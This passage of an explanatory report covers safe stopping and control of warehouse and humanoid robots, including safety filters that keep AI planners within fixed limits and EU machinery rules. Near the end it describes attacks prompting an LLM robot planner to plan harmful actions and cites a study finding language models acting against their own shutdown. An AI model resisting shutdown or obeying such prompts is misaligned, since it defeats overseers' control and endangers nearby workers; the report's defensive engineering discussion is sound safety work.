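- the stop buttons and the current speed limit;
- the estimate of the robot's own position;
- the warning lamp and horn.

The robot receives no new orders, map changes or permission to drive further. Under the VDA interface described earlier, it continues to the last point that the server released. This is safe only if the server keeps that stretch reserved. If the server treats the robot as stopped at its last reported position and sends another robot into the stretch once part of the network returns, the two could meet at a blind corner.

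A disconnected robot also cannot learn about changes people make on the floor. If a technician closes aisle 4, a disconnected robot that already has permission to enter will not be notified. A barrier at the entrance still keeps it out. Where there is no barrier, it is safer for robots to stop soon after losing the connection, even if some of them block an aisle.

Losing the vendor's cloud should matter much less than losing the fleet server, because robots can store their fault data and send it later, and software updates can wait. But a product may depend on the cloud in ways that buyers didn't notice, for instance to check a password or a licence. Guidance issued by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners in December 2025 therefore advises sites to ask whether a vendor's product can run on the premises or without constant access to its cloud. A site can also test this by disconnecting the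 internet for a whole shift before accepting the system. The test would also show what a deliberate shutdown by the maker might do.

This test is still necessary when a system is well protected against hackers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

When the network returns after half an hour, people may be standing in places that they would normally keep clear, and old commands may still be waiting in a queue. A careful restart would go as follows:

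1. **The robots stay where they are.** Each one reports its position, load, restrictions and any stop button that somebody has pressed. Those buttons stay latched.
2. **The server discards old orders.** It compares the reports with its own records and plans again. Each command carries an expiry time, so a start command from one minute past two cannot take effect at half past.
3. **Somebody checks the areas that the sensors do not cover.** This includes the arm's cell and the space under raised loads.
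4. **The robots restart one after another.** Each gives a warning signal and moves off slowly, and the server releases the next one only when the first has cleared its surroundings.

A robot that loses its connection for two seconds while moving between access points does not need all this. Its surroundings have hardly changed, so it can continue if its protective devices are working. The manufacturer has to set the longest outage after which the robot may continue this way. A minute seems too long, since a worker could lean a ladder against a stationary robot in that time.

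### From AI back to conventional control or manual work

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises operators of critical infrastructure to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual work. It recommends setting thresholds for this switch, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's results. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system and include the plan in their safety and incident procedures. The guidance is voluntary and was written for dams and water treatment plants as well as factories, but it also applies well to the warehouse.

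Suppose a learned vision model chooses how the stacking arm grips mixed boxes. The conventional fallback could be a fixed program that handles one size of box in one pattern. It would be slower overall because somebody would have to sort the boxes first. If this program fails too, people stack by hand with the arm locked off.

Neither fallback is automatically safe. A fixed program may put a box where an earlier one is missing, and the stack can tip over. Manual stacking brings several people into an area designed for a robot. The risk assessment therefore has to cover normal operation, the fallback and the changeover between them, when people may be in a hurry.

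People also need to remember how to do the work. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and suggest training staff to check its results against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. A warehouse could run the fallback for one shift a month. This reduces output somewhat, but if nobody has used the fallback for two years, staff may be unable to carry it out when they need it.

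### Needless stops or less margin?

A designer can make a machine stop at the slightest doubt, or let it tolerate small faults and keep working. Redundant sensors illustrate the drawback of each choice. Suppose a scanner misses one person in 1,000 and wrongly reports a person in one check out of 100, and scanners err independently.

| Arrangement | People missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
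| Two scanners, either can stop the robot | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Two scanners, both must agree | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three scanners, any two must agree | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

A third scanner removes most of the conflict, but scanners' mistakes are rarely independent. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects all the scanners, such as dust, every arrangement misses at least one person in 100,000. For the two best arrangements, that is at least several times the risk calculated by assuming independence, so cleaning the scanners may help more than buying another.

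A stationary robot rarely hurts anyone, and a rule of stopping at every doubt is easy to test and avoids arguments about how much margin is enough. But every stop brings a person to the machine for the kind of work in which the earlier accidents happened. CISA and ASD's ACSC also list distraction and further human error among the effects of false alarms, and advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a real sensor fault, and a monitor detects 99% of these faults but also raises an alarm on 1% of healthy trips. About ten of every eleven alarms will then be false.

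A machine should still stop by default when it cannot measure a fault, but a fault of known size can justify restricted operation. That operation needs a defined end as well as a speed limit. For example, a robot with a dusty scanner might drive to a cleaning station at 1.0 metre per second, along a route closed to pedestrians, and stay there until somebody has wiped the window. If it could keep delivering pallets at that speed, a busy shift leader would have little reason to have the scanner cleaned, and it might stay dusty for weeks.

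## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

Most of the machines described so far are harmless once the contactors have opened and the arm has come to rest. The stacking arm's vacuum gripper is an exception, because it needs power to hold a box. Other machines depend on power much more, and if they lose it at the wrong moment they drop, throw or spill what they are handling, or fall over.

### What the power was holding

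A crane that lifts steel plates with an electromagnet drops them when the current fails, unless a battery takes over. A lathe holds its workpiece in a powered clamp, and if the clamp opens while the spindle is still coasting, the workpiece can fly across the workshop. A foundry robot that freezes halfway through emptying a ladle of molten metal keeps pouring.

Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers such cases in several places. If safety requires a machine to stop in a particular order, section 1.2.3 requires devices that ensure that order. The lathe's controls must therefore brake the spindle first and open the clamp last. A clamp that grips by spring force and needs power only to open also meets the rule against dropping held pieces in a power failure, without any software.

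Section 1.2.4.3 requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. On the foundry robot, this would mean tilting the ladle back upright before the arm stops.

The same section exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk calls for. A machine with a heavy flywheel may qualify if its normal stop already brakes as hard as the shaft can bear. The exemption is narrow. The manufacturer must still fit a normal stop that brings the machine safely to a standstill, and if a well-designed stopping sequence would reduce the risk, the manufacturer must build it even if a crude power cut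 would be dangerous.

A maker of walking robots could therefore hardly rely on the exemption, since a controlled stop protects people. The rule on normal stops is harder to meet, because the machine must cut the energy to its actuators once it has stopped, and a robot that balances on two legs cannot do this while standing. The Regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, but it does not make clear whether staying upright is one. The travel exemption described earlier may cover the legs, but it does not cover the arms.

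### Shutting down a process plant in order

Perez contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Suppose a tank holds a tonne of liquid in which a reaction releases 50 kilowatts of heat, and a cooling system removes it. If someone cuts all the power, the cooling pump and the stirrer stop but the reaction continues. With a heat capacity of 2 kilojoules per kilogram and degree, the liquid warms by

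*50 / (1,000 × 2) = 0.025 °C per second*

or 1.5 degrees a minute. Many reactions run about twice as fast when they are 10 degrees warmer, so after seven minutes the liquid would be heating up at about twice that rate. Pressure rises with the temperature, and the tank may burst.

A safe shutdown of a chemical reactor starts by closing the valve that feeds in reactant. The stirrer and the cooling keep running until the liquid is cool. If the pressure still rises, a relief line carries the vapour somewhere safe. The pumps stop last. Designers can build part of this order into the hardware with springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when the power fails. Cooling water from a raised tank then flows without a pump.

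Closing the wrong valve can trap pressure, so not everyone may operate the valves. OSHA's process safety rule requires written procedures that describe when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators. An automatic protection system can also start the shutdown sequence when the temperature or pressure passes a limit. A passerby who notices a leak should raise the alarm or press a button that starts the whole sequence.

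With that button, anyone may still stop the machine, because the engineers have worked out the order in advance. A needless stop still carries risk. Perez points out that even on an escalator, where anybody may press the button, such a stop can injure the riders.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

A walking robot also needs a stopping sequence, but it has about a second to complete it. Established certification methods assume that a machine is safe without power, but a walking robot falls when it loses power. Ding and three other Siemens engineers call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

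To find the gap, they surrounded a humanoid robot with conventional safety equipment. The robot, a Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the space and a light curtain guarded the open side. If a person or the robot broke the curtain, or somebody pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command over the wireless safety link. The robot then had to come to a balanced standstill and stay there until somebody reset the system.

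Engineers can assess the curtain, the button and the safety controller by established methods, because they know how often such components fail and what share of the faults the system detects. In the Siemens reference design described earlier, two contactors complete the chain. Here, an ordinary onboard computer receives the command instead, and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing software carries it out. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, so engineers cannot calculate one for the whole chain.

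In the reference design, detection and evaluation together contribute 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The missing part, the robot's, would have to contribute less than about 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to keep the total below the level e limit of 10⁻⁷. That is one dangerous failure in more than ten million hours.

Ding and colleagues also installed an industrial software controller on the robot's computer, alongside the balancing software. This gives the stop command a standard interface on the robot, but part of the command's path is still uncertified because the computer is not built for safety functions. That part now begins where the controller passes the command to the balancing software.

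Some of the timings come from data sheets or settings, and others from measurements in the cell.

| Stage | Time | Basis | Established methods apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting | Yes |
| Watchdog reacts to a lost radio link | Up to 192 ms | Setting | Yes |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured | Yes |
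| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms | Measured | Yes |
| Robot processes the command | 5–20 ms | Measured | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video | No |

The robot's own part, which nobody can certify, takes up to 1.02 of the 1.27 seconds calculated earlier for a lost radio message, or four-fifths of the time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres in 1.27 seconds, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues limit its speed and the points it may walk to.

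They do not claim level e for the complete system, or any failure rate for the robot's part. They took the failure rates from the reference design and have not yet recalculated them for the devices in this cell. They planned eight test scenarios, including someone breaking the curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. So far they have published trial results only for loss of communication, from the twelve stops described earlier. Measurements of the stopping distance at different speeds are still to come.

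They tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1. But while the robot is standing under power, the stop looks more like category 2, which designers normally avoid for emergencies.

### Stopping in mid-step

With both feet on the ground, a humanoid can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In the simplest model of walking, which treats the robot as a single mass at constant height on weightless legs, the robot comes to rest if the foot lands this far ahead of the mass:

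*x = v √(h/g)*

Here *v* is the walking speed, *h* the height of the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.9 metres above the floor and a speed of 1 metre per second, *x* is 0.30 metres. If the stop command freezes the leg and the foot lands short of that distance, the body keeps moving past the foot and topples. At half the speed, *x* is only 0.15 metres, which is a good reason to make humanoids walk slowly near people.

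Braking harder is not always safer. On a wheeled robot, stronger braking shortens the stopping distance only until the wheels slip or the load shifts. An abrupt stop can make a humanoid fall by unbalancing it more than its software can correct. According to Ding and colleagues, the designer has to calculate the distance to the light curtain based on the slowest stop, which begins when the robot is on one foot.

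A falling robot can do serious harm. If a robot 1.75 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms falls so that its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 510 joules. A half-tonne pallet moving at 1.2 metres per second has 360 joules of kinetic energy. The robot can hit anyone within a radius of at least its own height, an area of nearly 10 square metres, and can reach further if it stumbles first or is holding a box.

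This area remains dangerous after the robot has stopped because, unlike a parked forklift, the robot needs working balancing software to stay upright. Until someone can quantify balancing failures, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting walking speed to one from which the robot can recover and adding physical protection against falls.

### Can software predict whether a stop will succeed?

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise in advance when stopping a robot is likely to fail. They recorded a G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. From these results, the network learned to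 estimate the probability that a stop would succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the robot before its situation gets worse.

The network correctly identified 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but only 70% of those from which it would succeed, in five runs of the real robot that were not in its training data. About 35% of the states in the training data were dangerous. At that proportion, for every 1,000 states, the monitor would miss 21 dangerous ones and raise 195 false alarms. It would signal a stop in more than half of all states, so the robot would get little work done.

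In most failures in the data, the robot's feet were still and its arms hit something during the stop. The results therefore apply more to picking and placing than to falling in mid-step. In simulation, floors with more grip reduced the share of dangerous states that the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because abrupt braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet.

With a stricter threshold, Sun and colleagues raised that share above 99% in simulation, although the monitor then recognised only 62% of the harmless states. They argue that 99% satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade in the IEC's standards for safety controls. This is not convincing, because level 2 accepts up to one failure in a hundred demands only for protection that is needed no more than once a year. For a function in constant use, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Three of the four Siemens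 engineers also worked on the monitor, and in their own study they say more cautiously that it can reduce the risk but does not supply the evidence for certification.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that the monitor could delay a premature stop. Waiting a third of a second for a foot to land might prevent a fall, but a false alarm would delay a stop that somebody urgently needs. If designers use the monitor this way, the delay should have a fixed upper limit, and the distance to the light curtain has to allow for it.

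### A standard in preparation

Current standards do not cover balancing robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. The standard ISO is drafting for other industrial mobile robots also excludes them.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and excludes robots that an operator steers throughout. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, will follow.

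The standard is not finished. It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). A public enquiry normally comes next. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version dated January 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had announced no publication date. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to meet the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 without a standard written for these machines.

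### How factories keep humanoids apart from people

For now, factories mostly rely on barriers. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company changed the stops on its humanoid robot, Digit, over several generations. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. The company later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Agility judged this still insufficient to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

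Barriers take up space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complains that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

Agility designed its new model, Digit 5, to work without them. The robot uses cameras or other sensors and AI to detect people, and then stops or sits down. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that a manager can stop it with a handheld device from another company, FORT Robotics, and that Agility plans to ship the robot in 2027. Sitting down is promising because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall. Even so, Claims Journal describes legged robots as less predictable and more dangerous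 near people than similar wheeled ones.

### Wait for certification, or accept the statistics?

One argument for keeping the barriers is that a fence protects people even when the balancing software fails in a way nobody expected. Another is that some claims of safety are premature. INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, warns in *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) that companies already sell autonomous machines, including humanoids, that they have declared compliant although the technology is not fully mature. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that several makers want humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, and objects that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about rare and messy situations.

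The argument for relying on statistics is that certified parts can fail too. A contactor's failure rate comes from tests, and no standard requires it to be zero. If a humanoid's controlled stop succeeds often enough, the argument goes, it should not matter that the robot needs power to stay safe. Fences also carry a risk of injury, since many of the accidents described earlier happened to people who had gone inside one to clear a fault.

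Showing that a robot can stop reliably without falling takes many trials. After *n* successful stops without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The twelve stops in the Siemens cell are compatible with a failure rate of 22%. Even 3,000 perfect stops would be compatible with one failure in 1,000. At that rate, 150 robots that each stopped for people ten times a day would fall three times every two days in total. Most of the falls would hit nobody, but few warehouses would accept them.

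To show that such a fleet would have no more than one fall a year, its maker would need about 1.6 million stops without a failure. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. If they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would demonstrate a rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, within the range of level a, the lowest. Demonstrating level e would take about 32 million hours without a dangerous failure.

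These figures also depend on conditions in use resembling those in the tests. That is a reasonable assumption for a contactor, which wears out in much the same way in every factory. But balancing software fails in particular situations, such as when one foot is on a wet patch, and a new version can fail in situations the old one handled, so each major update would require repeating much of the testing.

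But this evidence can be gathered away from people. If 150 fenced robots each made 100 stops a day at random moments in their stride, on wet and dry floors and with different loads, they would complete 1.6 million stops in under four months. Keeping the barriers until then seems better, because a robot that fell during the tests would not endanger anyone.

A robot could also sit down and switch off before anyone comes close, so that it would again be safe without power. Suppose it needs 1.3 seconds to stop and 3 seconds to sit. A person walks 6.9 metres in those 4.3 seconds, and the robot must be down before they come within 1.75 metres, the distance it could reach in a fall. It would therefore have to detect them at least 8.6 metres away, which is difficult where racks block the view. On a flat warehouse floor, it may be simpler to put the same arms on a stable wheeled base.

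## How can an AI controller be kept within limits it cannot change?

An AI controller stays within fixed limits if a simpler component, which the AI cannot reprogram, passes, changes or blocks every movement the AI commands before the machine carries it out. Engineers call this component a safety filter. They can assess it far more easily than they can assess the AI because it only has to determine whether the machine can still avoid harm after each command.

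Learned models make this arrangement more important. Gao and colleagues describe robots on which a language model chooses among the robot's existing skills, such as driving to a loading dock. On other robots, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a natural-language instruction directly into movements. Nobody can inspect such a model and determine what it will do in every situation.

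### From Simplex to safety filters

The idea comes from factories where people were afraid to update the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield with a small change to the control program. The plant never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process.

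Running the same software on three computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If only one computer gets the new version, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If two get the new version and it has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues paired a new, complex controller with a simple, trusted one in a design called Simplex. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the machine stays within safe limits. If the machine is about to leave them, the simple controller takes over. The complex controller can communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit, which it cannot bypass. In a demonstration, the researchers balanced a pendulum upright and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

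Engineers have since used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012). Crenshaw (2008) regards it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) open their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* with the case of a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

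Simplex switches from one controller to the other, whereas many newer filters keep the complex controller in charge and change its commands as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, either way, engineers don't have to repeat the safety assessment after each update to the complex controller. In the example warehouse, the vendor could install a new planner every month without anyone reassessing the speed limits. They add that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. This is sensible, since a planner that constantly runs into its limits depends on the filter working every time.

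### What a filter needs in order to work

A filter must keep running, and it needs trustworthy sensing, enough time to act, and a fallback that works from the machine's current state.

A machine can obey every rule even when an accident has become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A filter must therefore intervene while the machine can still recover, which may be long before anything looks wrong.

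The fallback depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can usually brake in a straight line. A humanoid robot in mid-step may first have to lower its raised foot to the ground, and a chemical reactor needs continued cooling. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires a fallback to bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain, without causing harm on the way.

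Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this proof. They used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16s, and the checks prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Engineers can therefore choose from more fallback controllers, but they still need to assess the checks and the aircraft model the checks use.

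A filter that has crashed gives no protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the switching logic run in every control cycle. If both share an operating system with the complex controller, one fault can disable all three. Some designs therefore put both on a separate chip. In the warehouse, both functions belong in the warehouse's safety controller, and the contactors should open if it stops responding.

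The designer also has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it regains control once the system is safe and stable again. If the planner then repeats the command that caused the problem, the robot may switch back and forth between driving and braking. After a few switches, the robot should stay stopped and call for human help.

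### A barrier in numbers

Many current filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula, *h(x)*, that measures how much room the machine has left. Here *x* is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The safe set consists of all states in which

*h(x) ≥ 0*

and the filter allows only commands that keep the machine in this set. For a mobile robot, *h* can be the clear distance *D* minus the stopping distance calculated earlier:

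*h(x) = D − (vt + v²/2a)*

Suppose the planner orders 1.5 metres per second, but dust has reduced the scanner's reliable range to 0.8 metres. With the same braking values as before, the planner's speed and the reduced limit give

*h = 0.8 − 1.575 = −0.775 m at 1.5 m/s*

*h = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 m at 1.0 m/s*

The filter replaces the planner's order with 1.0 metre per second, the closest speed that keeps *h* from becoming negative. Repeating the order does not change the result.

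While the scanner detects nothing, the clear 0.8 metres move with the robot, which can keep driving at 1.0 metre per second. When a pallet comes into range, *D* starts to shrink. The filter triggers full braking, and the robot stops just as it touches the pallet. This leaves no margin, and the filter may detect the pallet late because it checks only at intervals. With 20 checks a second, the robot can travel 5 centimetres between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, shrinking the permitted region by the most that the state can change in one interval. Using 0.75 metres instead of 0.8 lowers the speed limit to 0.96 metres per second.

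To avoid sudden interventions, a control barrier function also limits how quickly *h* may fall:

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

The designer chooses the positive number *α*. If *α* is 10 per second, *h* may fall at up to 2 metres per second when *h* is 20 centimetres, at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 2 centimetres, and not at all when it is zero. Several commands may satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the planner's order. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and says engineers have used them on many kinds of machine, including robot arms.

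The result depends heavily on the choice of *h*. For a light arm that can slow down almost at once, *h* can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. With *α* at 10 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away. The same formula would be dangerous on the mobile robot, because it would permit 1.5 metres per second until the robot was 15 centimetres from a person, and the robot travels 45 centimetres before its brakes act. Kim and colleagues note more generally that a geometric limit alone does not guarantee that there will still be a command that can prevent a violation.

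One solution, model predictive shielding, simulates each command before the machine accepts it. The simulation follows the planner for one more interval and then switches to the fallback. If the machine would end up safe, the planner continues. Otherwise the fallback starts immediately.

Kim and colleagues explain why this can be too cautious. Suppose a pallet stands in the aisle, and the planned path turns off a metre before it. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.575 metres to stop, so the shield brakes before the robot reaches the turn. Another method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the robot can follow the planner and still have a safe fallback afterwards. It finds that the robot can complete the turn and brake in the side aisle, so it lets the robot continue. But if the planner changes the path just before the turn, the robot can no longer stop in time. With an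 unpredictable AI planner, the robot should either follow the exact path that the filter has checked or stop earlier, as the shield requires.

### When the sensor is wrong

The filter calculates with whatever distance it receives. Suppose a person stands 0.8 metres in front of the robot, but the scanner misses them and reports 2 metres of clear floor. For the planner's order of 1.5 metres per second, the filter calculates

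*h = 2 − 1.575 = +0.425 m*

and passes the order. The robot hits the person at full speed, although every calculation in the filter was correct.

A designer can allow for small errors. If the scanner may overstate distances by up to 10 centimetres, the filter subtracts 10 centimetres from every reading, and the speed limit for a reading of 0.8 metres falls from 1.0 to 0.92 metres per second. This margin does not help when the scanner fails to detect a person, because that error has no useful upper limit. The protection is therefore no more reliable than the sensor, so even an excellent filter that relies on an ordinary camera is only about as reliable as the camera.

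### Filters on robots driven by AI models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier filter on vision-language-action models, using a simulated benchmark they built. A robot arm has to move household objects with an obstacle nearby or directly in its path, in 32 scenarios with 50 attempts each. Before each attempt, a second AI model names the most dangerous obstacle in the camera picture, and software fits an egg-shaped envelope around it. The filter then keeps the gripper's own envelope from touching the obstacle's.

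Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended this filter to the wrist and forearm and made it follow a moving obstacle. Agarwal tested it in simulation with a stationary obstacle and five kinds of obstacle movement, making 624 attempts for each, and then ran a small set of trials with a real arm.

| Experiment | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
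|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filters prevented more than half of the collisions without retraining the AI model. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the arm also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid what it was looking for. The calculation is fast, taking less than half a millisecond per step on a powerful graphics card in Hu and colleagues' tests and about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor in Agarwal's.

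The remaining collision rates are much too high for protecting people. The benchmark is strict, since it counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, and its scenes deliberately put obstacles in the way. But Agarwal's rate with the filter was 13.2% even when counting only recorded contact between robot and obstacle. At that rate, an arm doing one such task a minute would touch an obstacle about eight times an hour, whereas the lowest performance level, a, allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

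Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the envelopes fully enclose both of them. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as a misidentified obstacle or an envelope that is too small, and some to the unprotected parts of the arm. Agarwal tested how much perception mattered. When the obstacle moved 30 centimetres away during the task, the arm collided in 46.0% of attempts without the filter and 22.4% with it. When the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the arm still collided in 18.4% of attempts, so better perception would have prevented only a small share of the remaining collisions. The filter left the elbow and upper arm unprotected, only estimated how the forearm would move, and ignored the obstacle's speed, which probably explains much of the rest.

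Agarwal also measured how much benefit the filter loses when its information about an obstacle's position is out of date. The filter kept 82% of its benefit when the obstacle had moved 2.5 centimetres since the filter last located it, but only 28% when it had moved 5 centimetres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in about a thirtieth of a second.

When no command satisfies all the conditions at once, Agarwal's filter executes the AI model's original command and records the event. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but it removes the protection when the filter has found no safe way to continue. An industrial filter should instead stop the arm or use whatever fallback is safe for that machine.

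Filters can also leave the robot stuck. In one of Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts in which the arm avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that a filter can push the arm into positions that the AI model rarely saw in training, where it behaves erratically. In a factory, someone would then have to go in and fix the problem, which carries the risks described earlier.

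The methods are improving quickly. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a newer filter that avoided more collisions and completed more tasks than Hu and colleagues' filter on the same benchmark.

### Checking a plan made by a language model

A barrier function can keep a robot from driving into someone, but it does not stop the robot from obeying an order to park in front of a fire exit. When a language model plans whole tasks, the plan has to be filtered before the barrier function filters the robot's movements.

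Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested such a filter, called RoboGuard, on a wheeled robot whose planner used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They attacked the planner with prompts designed to make it plan something harmful. The filter works in two stages:

1. A second language model, which never receives the user's text, applies general rules such as "do not harm humans" to the robot's current map. It writes the result as precise logical conditions, for example that the robot must not enter a certain region.
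2. A conventional program checks the plan against these conditions. If the plan breaks one, the robot gets a safe plan instead.

The filter cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to below 2.5%, without hurting its performance on safe plans. The second stage comes with a mathematical proof that the final plan always meets the conditions. But a language model wrote those conditions, so if it overlooks the fire exit, the program will approve a plan that blocks the exit, and the proof will still hold. Letting through up to one unsafe plan in forty is a great improvement under deliberate attack, but it is far from what a safety function needs.

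Fixed rules can let unsafe commands through. In tests for *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), methods based on constraints approved between 26% and 39% of unsafe commands. Methods based on language models approved none, but deferred so many safe commands that they were impractical. The paper's own system, SafeGate, also approved none and deferred safe commands less often. A site could use such a gate to catch unsafe commands early, as long as the scanner, the speed limit and the stop circuit work without it.

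An AI planner should also be unable to change these protections. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that language models in tests have sometimes acted against their own shutdown. Designers should therefore not rely on instructing the model to allow itself to be stopped. The filter and the stop circuit should run on separate hardware, and neither the planner nor any account it can use should have write access to them. The emergency stop circuit in the example warehouse already meets this condition.

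### EU rules for machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets additional requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer might argue that the term excludes a model that stops learning before it is sold. The general ban on dangerous changes would still apply to that model because it covers every control system.

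**The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.** A filter can enforce the movement space well by comparing the robot's position, speed and reach with fixed limits. The task is harder to enforce. If the stacking arm may lift only boxes, the system has to determine whether the object in the gripper is a box. Where it cannot do this reliably, the designer can limit the task physically, for instance with a fence opening that lets through only boxes of a certain size.

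**It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.** The European Parliament and Council did not specify who must be able to correct it, or how. But a machine that only the vendor's cloud can correct would hardly comply, because nobody could correct it during a network failure. The site should at least be able to restrict the machine locally, for example by lowering its speed limit or returning to an earlier version of the planner.

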